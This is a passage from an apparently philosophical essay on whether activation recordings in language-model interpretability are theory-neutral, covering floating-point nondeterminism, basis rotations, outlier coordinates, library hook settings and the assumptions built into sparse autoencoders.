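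Fodor faced a similar difficulty with attention, which he calls "a wild card" in the 1988 reply. Two people looking at the same apparatus may attend to different parts of it. He answers that scientists can agree beforehand on what matters, such as where the dial points rather than the colour of its numerals. They may then all see the same thing. Likewise, researchers choose *which* activations to record when they design an experiment, but their theory cannot change the number that a given hook returns. Observers can count on getting the same number only if they share the code, though, and camps that each write their own may never record the same quantity.

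People can inspect code, which gives it a great advantage over eyes. Psychologists still disagree about which assumptions vision uses in the Müller-Lyer figure. But if the code and weights are public, anyone who suspects that a rival's recording hook leaves out something important can read it, change a line and run it again.

Researchers can sometimes use a record made for one purpose to answer a later question. Khatri did not save the text his models generated, but he did save their scores for every possible next token. Since the models always chose the highest-scoring token, he could work out afterward which tokens they had produced, but only at the positions he had recorded. If two runs diverged and then matched again between those positions, he would miss the difference.

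Automatic recording does not stop people from ignoring what they record. When Worthington went back to his old drawings, he found some irregular splashes that he had dismissed as accidents.

### Why the same network returns different numbers

The third step of the argument requires the same machine as well as the same weights, input and code. The machine matters because computers round when they add floating-point numbers, so two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get different results. This condition would hardly matter if observations in interpretability were exactly precise and experiments perfectly reproducible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim.

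A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
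- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

The same three numbers thus have different sums depending on the order in which they are added. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 7 in BF16, both orders give the same result. FP32 only reduces the problem, however, and other sums still depend on order.

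A transformer adds up thousands of products to compute each number in a vector. To save time, a GPU splits these sums into parts, and the best way to split them depends on the chip and on the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying results from the same input to changes in batch size, which change the order of addition. On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The paper rejects, for language models, the common explanation that results vary because parallel parts of a chip finish their work at different speeds. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical results every time.

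The effect on text can be large. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

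Yuan and colleagues ran models under twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. When one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in BF16, its answers to over 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups. In FP32, the figure was only 2.2 percent. Answers begin to diverge where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one BF16 example, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent under one set-up, while under another "have" was more probable by a hundredth of a percentage point.

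These results concern text, which exaggerates small numerical differences because one changed token alters everything after it. Khatri measured the activations themselves in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives his results when he varied only the batch size, using 4, 8 and 16. The second column shows how far the vector at the last prompt token typically moved, relative to the vector's length.

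| Format | Typical change in the activation vector | Runs with a different first token | Runs on different tokens by token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | None in Llama and Qwen; 0.00005% in Gemma | 0% | 0% |
| FP16 | 0.17% in Llama; 0.13% in Qwen | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| BF16 | 1.3% in Llama; 1.0% in Qwen; 0.5% in Gemma | 2.1% | 25% |

FP16 has three more binary digits of precision than BF16, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. The changes in Llama and Qwen were also about eight times smaller with FP16, which is good evidence that the variation is only rounding error.

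Changing the chip has a similar effect. Cooper and colleagues ran the same seven FP32 matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU. With Nvidia's standard software, none of the seven results was identical on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed, although by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. When they fixed the order of addition, every number matched bit for bit on all three chips.

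Researchers disagree about how such differences develop inside a network. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the input vectors of two models in FP32. Rounding erased most of the changes before they reached the final vector, but a few grew enormously relative to their original size, which the team calls chaotic. Khatri found that differences typically grew by only 1 percent per block. The findings may be compatible, because differences might grow quickly until they reach the size of ordinary rounding noise and then level off. Islam and colleagues started from changes far smaller than that noise, and the largest change they report in the final vector is about 0.015.

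### Precision or neutrality

None of this variation comes from the researchers' theories. Two researchers who agree about everything will get different vectors if one uses an A100 and the other an H100. Rounding does not threaten observer-invariance, which requires only that researchers with different theories get the same vector when everything else is the same, as they will if they share a machine and a batch size.

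Rounding could still make a set-up favour one theory if it pushed readings consistently in one direction. Khatri tested for this by comparing results for batches of 4, 8 and 16. If larger batches shifted activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 should equal the distance from 4 to 8 plus the distance from 8 to 16. Instead, all three distances were about the same, as they would be if each batch size produced its own random error.

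He also trained probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to recognize spam messages and positive film reviews. Only 0.076 percent of the probes' classifications at the last prompt token changed when he varied batch size, number format and, in some cases, the GPU.

For most purposes, then, activations meet a standard like Fodor's "encapsulated enough". Ong and colleagues rely on this when they compare a company's stored activations with those a suspicious customer recomputes. In 2,000 responses from a Llama model, the two computations gave the same exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) for 99.2 percent of the 64 largest values in the last layer and 91.5 percent of all 4,096 values. Their method made no errors in distinguishing honest runs from runs with a different model, prompt or number format, even when the honest parties used different GPUs.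 Parties who distrust each other could therefore use activations as common evidence.

Imprecision can indirectly affect neutrality when a dispute depends on differences no larger than the noise. Suppose one theory predicts which stored activations lie closest to a given one. Khatri's measurements imply that changing the batch size in BF16 replaced roughly 3 percent of an activation's ten nearest neighbours on average. A researcher who tried several set-ups and reported the result most favourable to the theory would then be using the theory to select the evidence. Opponents could expose this by rerunning the experiment in FP32 or with a fixed order of addition.

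Generated text needs more care because once two runs produce different tokens, the network is no longer processing the same input. At the twentieth generated token, the probes' classifications changed between runs for 12.9 percent of examples where the runs had produced different tokens, but for only 0.15 percent of those where the recorded tokens matched. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving one version of the text and feeding it to the model in every run.

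The two halves of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim hold under different descriptions of what researchers are observing. If the network is a mathematical function of real numbers, as they describe it, it has one exact value at each step, and a recorded activation only approximates that value. If the network is instead the program as it runs on a particular chip, the recording is exact, but another chip may produce a different one. Engineers can make recordings both exact and reproducible by fixing the order of addition, but this slows the computation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. Cooper and colleagues' method is faster than earlier ones that compute in FP32, but it fixes the order only in the matrix multiplications of the linear layers, not in attention or normalization.

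This ambiguity also shows a limit of the extra premise. Islam and colleagues found sudden jumps in BF16, FP32 and the still finer FP64. Someone who identifies the network with the ideal function can dismiss the jumps as arithmetic errors, while someone who identifies it with the running program can count them as part of its behaviour. Both would accept every recorded number but disagree about whether the numbers describe the network or the machine. The recording cannot settle this disagreement, because each side starts from a different account of what the instrument measures.

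## How the coordinate system and the point of reading shape an activation

A change of axes can alter every number in an activation without changing the model's predictions, whereas rounding usually affects only the last digits. The numbers also depend on where in the computation the researcher places the hook, so "the activation at layer 20" does not identify a single set of numbers.

A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. Researchers normally write the residual stream in the basis that the model's code uses, where each number in the stored array is one coordinate. The network would make the same predictions in many other bases.

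### One network in two sets of axes

A layer uses the residual stream mainly by multiplying it by weights. Suppose the stream holds the vector h, and a unit in the next layer has the weights w. The unit receives the product w·h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If an engineer replaces h with Qh and w with Qw, the product stays the same:

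(Qw)·(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = wᵀh = w·h

Take h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 2), and let Q have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

- The original product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.
- The new activation is (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4, −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4) = (5, 0).
- The new weights are (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2, −0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = (2.2, 0.4).
- The new product is 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 11.

The next unit receives 11 in both versions, but a researcher who counts active coordinates will find two in the first and one in the second. Someone who believes that most units in a network are inactive could cite the second count as support, although both versions perform the same computation.

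To rotate a whole transformer, an engineer has to rotate the table of starting vectors, all the weights that write to the residual stream and all the weights that read from it, including the unembedding. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the rotated network gives the same outputs as the original, provided its normalisation steps are of a suitable kind.

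Normalisation rescales the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't affect it. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, and this depends on the axes. For example, Q rotates (3, 4) to (5, 0). Subtracting the average after the rotation gives (2.5, −2.5), but subtracting it before gives (−0.5, 0.5), which Q then rotates to (0.1, 0.7). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the average singles out one direction, the one in which all the entries are equal. Both kinds of normalisation usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which also depends on the axes.

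SliceGPT removes two obstacles to rotating the residual stream's coordinates, LayerNorm's mean subtraction and its per-channel scales. It folds the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream and the scales into the weights that read from it. The converted model computes the same function with plain RMSNorm, and engineers can then rotate the coordinates freely.

SliceGPT shrinks a model by describing its activations along axes ranked by how much the activations vary, then removing the axes with the least variation. Removing 25 percent of the axes raised the perplexity of Llama-2-70B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 3.32 to 4.60. Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to compare this with a method that deletes the rows or columns of weights with the smallest norms. Deleting just a few raised perplexity into the thousands, so a small norm was a poor sign that a row or column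 was unimportant.

They also found that the best axes differed from block to block, so they added a matrix to convert the stream from one block's axes to the next block's. In a model like this, the seventh coordinate at one layer has no special connection with the seventh coordinate at the next.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotations to help with quantization, the storage of numbers with very few bits. Quantization works badly when one number is far larger than the rest. The rotation makes each new coordinate a sum or difference of many old ones, so an activation with 64 in one of 4,096 coordinates and zeros elsewhere could become 1 or −1 in every coordinate. In the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B, the rotation removed the unusually large values from the feed-forward input. Apart from rounding, the model's output did not change.

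Engineers can also multiply one coordinate by a constant and divide the weights applied to it by the same constant. *SmoothRot* (2025) combines this scaling with QuaRot's rotations just before the last matrix of the feed-forward layer, and reduces values that often exceeded 1,000 to less than 0.5. The size of an activation therefore means little unless the weights applied to it are also known.

### Steps that fix the axes

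Some operations do depend on the axes. Inside a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (−1, 2) into (0, 2), which the matrix Q then rotates to (1.6, 1.2). If the engineer rotates first, (−1, 2) becomes (1, 2), and ReLU leaves that unchanged. The two orders give different results, so engineers can't rotate the inputs to the ReLU and undo the rotation in later weights. They can still reorder the neurons and, with ReLU, rescale each by a positive number.

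Researchers call a basis *privileged* if something about the network makes its axes different from other directions. An elementwise nonlinearity privileges the basis formed by the neurons it acts on. QuaRot therefore has to rotate these activations while the model runs, after the nonlinearity. It also rotates queries and keys while the model runs, because Llama-type models insert position information between the key weights and the attention scores.

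The word "neuron" hides the difference. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use it for any single entry of a layer's output vector, as well as for the entries inside a feed-forward layer. They note that researchers can search through neurons without adding anything to the model, whereas other directions require an extra tool such as a classifier. This makes neurons convenient to study, but for a coordinate of the residual stream, the convenience comes from how the code stores the vector, and no nonlinearity acts on that coordinate directly.

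### Outlier coordinates and the optimiser

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other, contrary to what this reasoning predicts. Tim Dettmers drew attention to this evidence in 2022. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

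"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" uses kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme, to test whether activations line up with particular coordinate axes. If a network represents things in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should resemble draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it down almost exactly to 3. The excess therefore came from how the activations lined up with the axes used in the code.

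Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that does not depend on the axes did not remove them. Rotating a finished model barely changed its performance, which counted against the idea that outliers help the model cope with rounding. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in the stream was about 3. But in a model that used one rotation throughout, the outliers reappeared in the axes the layers computed in.

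That left Adam as the main suspected cause. Adam is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting weights during training, and it scales the change to each weight according to that weight's history. Because it scales each weight's change separately, its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues said they had not conclusively proved that Adam was the cause.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training a 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not favour any axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to match Adam's performance.

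Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, kept Adam's speed with an optimiser called OrthoAdam. It rotates the gradients into random axes, applies Adam's calculation there, and rotates the result back. The table shows some of their results for models with 130 million parameters. They trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others.

| Optimiser | Learned scales in each normalisation step | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
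|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, a relative of Adam | One | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The last row shows that Adam is not the only possible cause, since giving each coordinate its own scale brought the outliers back. Outliers also survive under Adam without such scales. The two results are consistent if either source of dependence on the axes is enough to produce outliers. There may be other sources. *μnit Scaling* (2025) compares models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and finds outliers in the block inputs under the standard way of scaling weights but not under its own. It does not identify the mechanism.

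Researchers also cannot assume that every new model has outliers. The optimiser Muon adjusts a weight matrix as a whole, rather than number by number. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined it with single-scale normalisation and other changes to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers (*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*). The developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but developers typically still use Adam for parameters such as embeddings and biases (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular model's axes are privileged.

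It is harder to say what outliers mean. Kaul and colleagues observed that they occupy the same coordinates whatever the input, and suggested that they correspond to nothing meaningful in it. *S2D* (2026) takes the more moderate view that the directions carry meaning but their extreme sizes are mostly by-products of training. A by-product can still matter to the finished model, though. *PreQuant* (2023) describes work by Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, who found that disabling a very small number of outlier features disrupts the language model BERT. QuaRot's rotation spreads the large component over many coordinates without changing the vector's length, so it does not show that a model can do without that component.

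This episode supports part of Fodor's picture of observation. Elhage and colleagues had a mathematical theory that predicted the coordinates would look ordinary, but the recorded numbers did not fit that prediction. They could not have discovered this if the theory had determined the numbers. Still, they did not have to give up the theory. Caples and Neuhaus conclude that the mathematics of the architecture was sound but left out training.

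### Before or after each step

Where an activation is recorded matters even if everyone uses the same axes. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (30, 40) into the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13), so the two activations differ tenfold in magnitude if recorded before normalisation and not at all if recorded afterward. Neither reading is more accurate. The first shows how hard it will be for later layers to change the residual stream's direction, and the second shows what the next layer receives.

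A hook before a ReLU can distinguish −3 from −0.1, but after the ReLU both values are 0. A researcher needs the earlier reading to see how close a neuron came to switching on, and the later one to see what the neuron passed on.

In an attention layer, a researcher can record each head's output or only the sum. If one head adds 5 along some direction and another subtracts 5, the per-head readings show two strong, opposed contributions, but the two cancel in the sum. Later layers receive only the sum, so the per-head readings describe how the layer produced its output, and the summed reading describes the output itself.

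Shared names for hook points do not remove these differences. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that hooks such as "hook_attn_in" normally return the residual stream before normalisation. In models such as OLMo 2, which normalise at a different point in the block, the affected hooks return the residual stream after attention. Some DeepSeek models store keys and values in a compressed form that does not split cleanly, so the library omits the usual separate key and value hooks.

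### Library settings that change the numbers

Until 2026, TransformerLens altered a model's weights by default when it loaded them. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced in April a new loading method that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. If one person loads GPT-2 the old way and another loads it the new way, they can therefore get different vectors from the same prompt at the same hook point.

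The old processing makes four main changes:

- **Folding in the normalisation scales.** The library multiplies the learned scales into the next weight matrix. The vector that comes out of normalisation changes, but the product with the next weights does not.
- **Centring the writing weights.** It adjusts the weights that write to the stream so that each vector they add has an average entry of zero. LayerNorm would have subtracted the average anyway. In the two-dimensional example, a stream of (3, 4) would become (−0.5, 0.5).
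- **Centring the unembedding.** It subtracts the average from the scores for all the tokens. If a three-token vocabulary had scores of 5, 3 and 1, they would become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same.
- **Moving value biases.** Each head's values can include a constant that does not depend on the input. The library transfers these constants to the output of the whole layer, which changes the per-head readings but not their effect on the stream.

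The second change, centring, is harmless only in models that use LayerNorm. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so centring would generally change the predictions of a model that uses it.

All four preserve predictions in exact arithmetic, but rounding can matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their feed-forward networks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a small error may switch a token to a different network. In tests on Mixtral, the errors in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The library recommends skipping the processing for mixture-of-experts models.

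Researchers' ideas can affect the numbers through these settings. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, centring the unembedding makes output scores slightly more interpretable, because users will be less misled by components that raise every score equally. This reason is sensible, but it also involves a judgment about which part of a score deserves attention. Centring was the default for years, and users who kept it accepted that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

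The documentation also states that using unprocessed weights to calculate how components contribute to output scores gives "different (wrong)" results. "Wrong" is fair if the calculation skips the learned normalisation scales, because the network applies them. A researcher could correct this mistake by applying the scales separately. But the network's predictions give no reason to call centred scores right and uncentred scores wrong, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions.

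None of this undermines observer-invariance, provided that researchers report the library version and settings along with the hook point.

### What makes two activations similar

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because it depends only on dot products and lengths, rotating both vectors in the same way does not change it.

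The cosine similarity between two activations can change under transformations that leave the model's predictions unchanged. The unembedding multiplies the final normalised vector h by a weight matrix, with no further normalisation in between, so an engineer can replace h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and adjust the weights to compensate. Suppose two activations at that point are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Tripling the second coordinate gives (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the similarity drops to 0.32. If the engineer also divides the second entry of each token's unembedding vector by three, the token scores stay exactly the same.

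Lengths and angles depend on an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Cosine similarity uses the standard rule, in which every axis counts equally, but the predictions alone do not determine which rule to use at this point in the network. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a different rule, the causal inner product, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). It is chosen to put two concepts at right angles if each can change without affecting the other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman.

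The causal inner product gives angles a meaning only for someone who accepts that the network represents the relevant concepts as directions, so similarity under it could not serve as neutral evidence in a dispute about whether the network does so. The standard rule for measuring angles is not automatically neutral either, because it assumes that the scales of the stored coordinates are the ones that matter.

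Centring activations, by subtracting each vector's mean from its components, can change their cosine similarity even though a LayerNorm model computes the same result from either version. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. After centring, they become (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with a similarity of −1. The effect is extreme in two dimensions, but centring can also change similarities in higher dimensions.

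Outliers have the opposite effect, making unrelated activations look alike. Two vectors with 4,096 unrelated entries of about 1 or −1 have a cosine similarity near 0. If both also hold 100 in one extra coordinate, the similarity rises to about 0.71. Rotating the vectors would hide the outlier without lowering the similarity.

### Quantities that do not depend on the axes

A defender of neutral observation can reply that researchers should rely only on quantities that these transformations leave unchanged. Physicists do something similar when they report the distance between two points rather than the points' coordinates. In a transformer with RMSNorm whose learned scales have been folded into the weights, the following quantities survive any rotation of the residual stream:

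- the predicted probabilities, and the differences between token scores
- the attention scores, and the inputs to feed-forward neurons
- the lengths of activations at a given point in the stream, and the angles between them
- the amount by which activations vary along their principal components
- the effect of patching a whole activation, if both runs use the same axes

Other transformations also change activations without changing what the network computes. Multiplying everything written to the residual stream by the same constant changes the lengths but not their ratios, and RMSNorm cancels the constant before the next layer. Within a head, an engineer can often double the queries and halve the keys without changing the attention scores. TransformerLens's documentation calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason. The head's behaviour depends only on how the query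 weights combine with the key weights, and how the value weights combine with the output weights.

These quantities are a good common basis for many disputes. If two researchers disagree about whether information about the Eiffel Tower is in the stream at layer 20, they can both accept the result of swapping the whole vector without having to treat its coordinates as meaningful. But the result of setting a single coordinate to zero depends on the axes. Zeroing the first coordinate of (3, 4) in the original axes leaves (0, 4), while the same vector is (5, 0) in the rotated axes, so zeroing its first coordinate there leaves (0, 0).

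But the list leaves out outlier coordinates, the number of active coordinates and kurtosis. Someone who recorded only unchanging quantities could not have discovered that Adam lines activations up with the axes, which is a fact about how real networks develop. This alignment also has practical consequences. When Kaul and colleagues applied a simple 4-bit quantization to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, its perplexity rose from 10.2 to more than 2 million. The perplexity of their own 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained to avoid outliers, rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

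Two networks can therefore be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. A model and its rotated copy make the same predictions in exact arithmetic, but they can behave very differently after quantization, and further training with Adam can make them diverge. Which quantities count as unchanged depends on whether "the same network" means the same function, the same behaviour on low-precision hardware or the same response to training.

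Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence identifies a group of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, rather than a single true one, and that new kinds of test can divide the group further. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet distinguishes them. Quantization similarly distinguishes a network from its rotated copy.

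Leaving out the coordinates does not make the remaining evidence more objective. A vector with a stated basis is as objective as a temperature in Celsius, and anyone who knows the change of basis Q can convert it exactly. But a researcher who treats the coordinates as the network's working parts needs evidence that the axes are special.

Quantities that stay the same when the axes are rotated do not reveal which features the network uses either. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 in any rotated axes, but the length doesn't show whether the network represents one thing with strength 5 or two things with strengths 3 and 4. Training a sparse autoencoder selects one of these descriptions only by assuming that few features are active at once.

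## Learned features, labels and circuit descriptions

Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping to recover the features a network uses. A trained autoencoder's outputs are measurements, but the procedure that produces them depends on a theory of how networks store information.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

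f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into a list f, usually much longer than x, whose entries are never negative and mostly zero. Each entry is the value of one *latent*, a term that leaves open whether it matches a feature of the network. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the following loss small across many activations:

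L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) measures how much latent activity the reconstruction uses, and λ sets the weight of S(f).

The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so the design assumes that each feature is a direction and that the feature's strength is the length along that direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, that all are. They cite evidence that the strong version is false for some models.

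The penalty S(f) reflects an assumption that few features are active at once. The squared error carries a less obvious assumption because it gives every axis the same weight. An autoencoder can therefore drop a small component with little increase in this error, even if later layers depend on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that two popular designs, TopK and JumpReLU, rely on a similar conjecture, that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important.

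When two descriptions reconstruct an activation equally well, only the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower loss. For example, if the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) is the sum of two latents, each with value 1. If the dictionary also holds (1, 1)/√2, a direction of length 1 midway between them, a single latent with value √2, about 1.41, can reconstruct the same activation. Both descriptions are exact, so the first term of the loss is zero for each. Switching from the first to the second reduces the penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ if S(f) is the sum of the values, and from 2λ to λ if it is the number of active latents.

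The value of 1.41 can also change slightly with the penalty. If S(f) is the sum of the values and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at about 1.31, because lowering the value from 1.41 to 1.31 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

Suppose (1, 0) stands for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", and later layers use the two separately. The penalty would still favour a latent for "blue square". Leask and colleagues give a larger example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a coloured shape, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Training therefore favours the combinations, even if colour and shape vary independently.

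### The geometry that each design assumes

Designs differ mainly in the function σ, which decides which latents stay active. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions built into several designs about how a network arranges its concepts, by examining which activations switch a given latent on. For a latent to respond to only one concept, the region of activations that switch it on has to match the region the concept occupies.

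| Design | Latents that stay active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a positive input | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | The k with the largest inputs | Angles separate concepts, and all concepts have the same number of dimensions |
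| SpaDE | Those whose prototypes are closest to the activation | Distance separates concepts |

A flat boundary cannot always isolate a concept. If three concepts lie along a line, for example, no single flat boundary separates the middle one from the other two. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most about 0.5 on a cluster that a flat boundary could not. SpaDE, their own design, scored 1 on both.

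In a second test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, and it explained 80 percent of a cluster's variation only when that number exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more latents for the more complex clusters.

The clusters had exactly the properties that the analysis predicted would cause trouble, so these tests show what happens when an assumption fails but don't measure how often it fails in real networks. There is some evidence that it does fail there. Hindupur and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In a vision model, SpaDE also had latents that matched some classes of photograph perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps. But scoring a latent this way requires a list of the right concepts, which nobody has for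 a large language model.

Because SpaDE makes an assumption of its own, Hindupur and colleagues do not present it as the best design for every purpose. Its values also have a different meaning from those of methods that treat concepts as directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts those methods, in which a latent's value can grow without limit, with methods that treat concepts as points, in which each reconstruction is a weighted average of landmarks. SpaDE's values always sum to 1, as the weights in such an average do, so a value of 0.5 is a share of the total rather than an intensity.

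A reader therefore needs to know the sparse autoencoder's design before comparing a latent value of 0.5 with anything else. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design assumptions, among other things, make it hard to judge how effective the method is.

### Whether latents are basic units

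The size of the dictionary matters as well as its design. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test whether a large enough autoencoder would find such a set, as some researchers had hoped, they trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

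They first showed that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete by moving latents into them from larger ones. If adding a latent improves the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. Because testing every combination would take too long, they sorted latents by cosine similarity. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

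Larger dictionaries had the opposite fault, because their directions could be broken down into more general parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions learned by one of their original autoencoders. The meta-SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from its own dictionary of 2,304. The direction for a latent they describe as "Albert Einstein" broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

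Training a meta-SAE also assumes that its inputs are sparse sums of directions, which weakens this evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions it was trained on, and the rest might include whatever distinguishes the Einstein latent from a sum of its parts. However, its directions resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations, so they are less likely to be artifacts of the second round of training.

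Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. Researchers who want a single true list of features would find this more troubling than Williams and colleagues, who point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which are the real parts of an animal. But even if dictionaries of different sizes are all legitimate, they are not interchangeable as evidence, because the number of features a researcher counts as active on a prompt depends partly on the dictionary size chosen.

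### Agreement without freedom from theory

Once training ends, a sparse autoencoder is as encapsulated as a hook. Researchers with opposed theories will all get 1.41 from it for the activation (1, 1), so the reading doesn't depend on who takes it. But the claim "this activation contains one feature with strength 1.41" is true only if the network represents things as directions and the direction of (1, 1) is one of them. Freezing the autoencoder's weights doesn't remove that condition, so an encapsulated reading can still rest on assumptions about the network.

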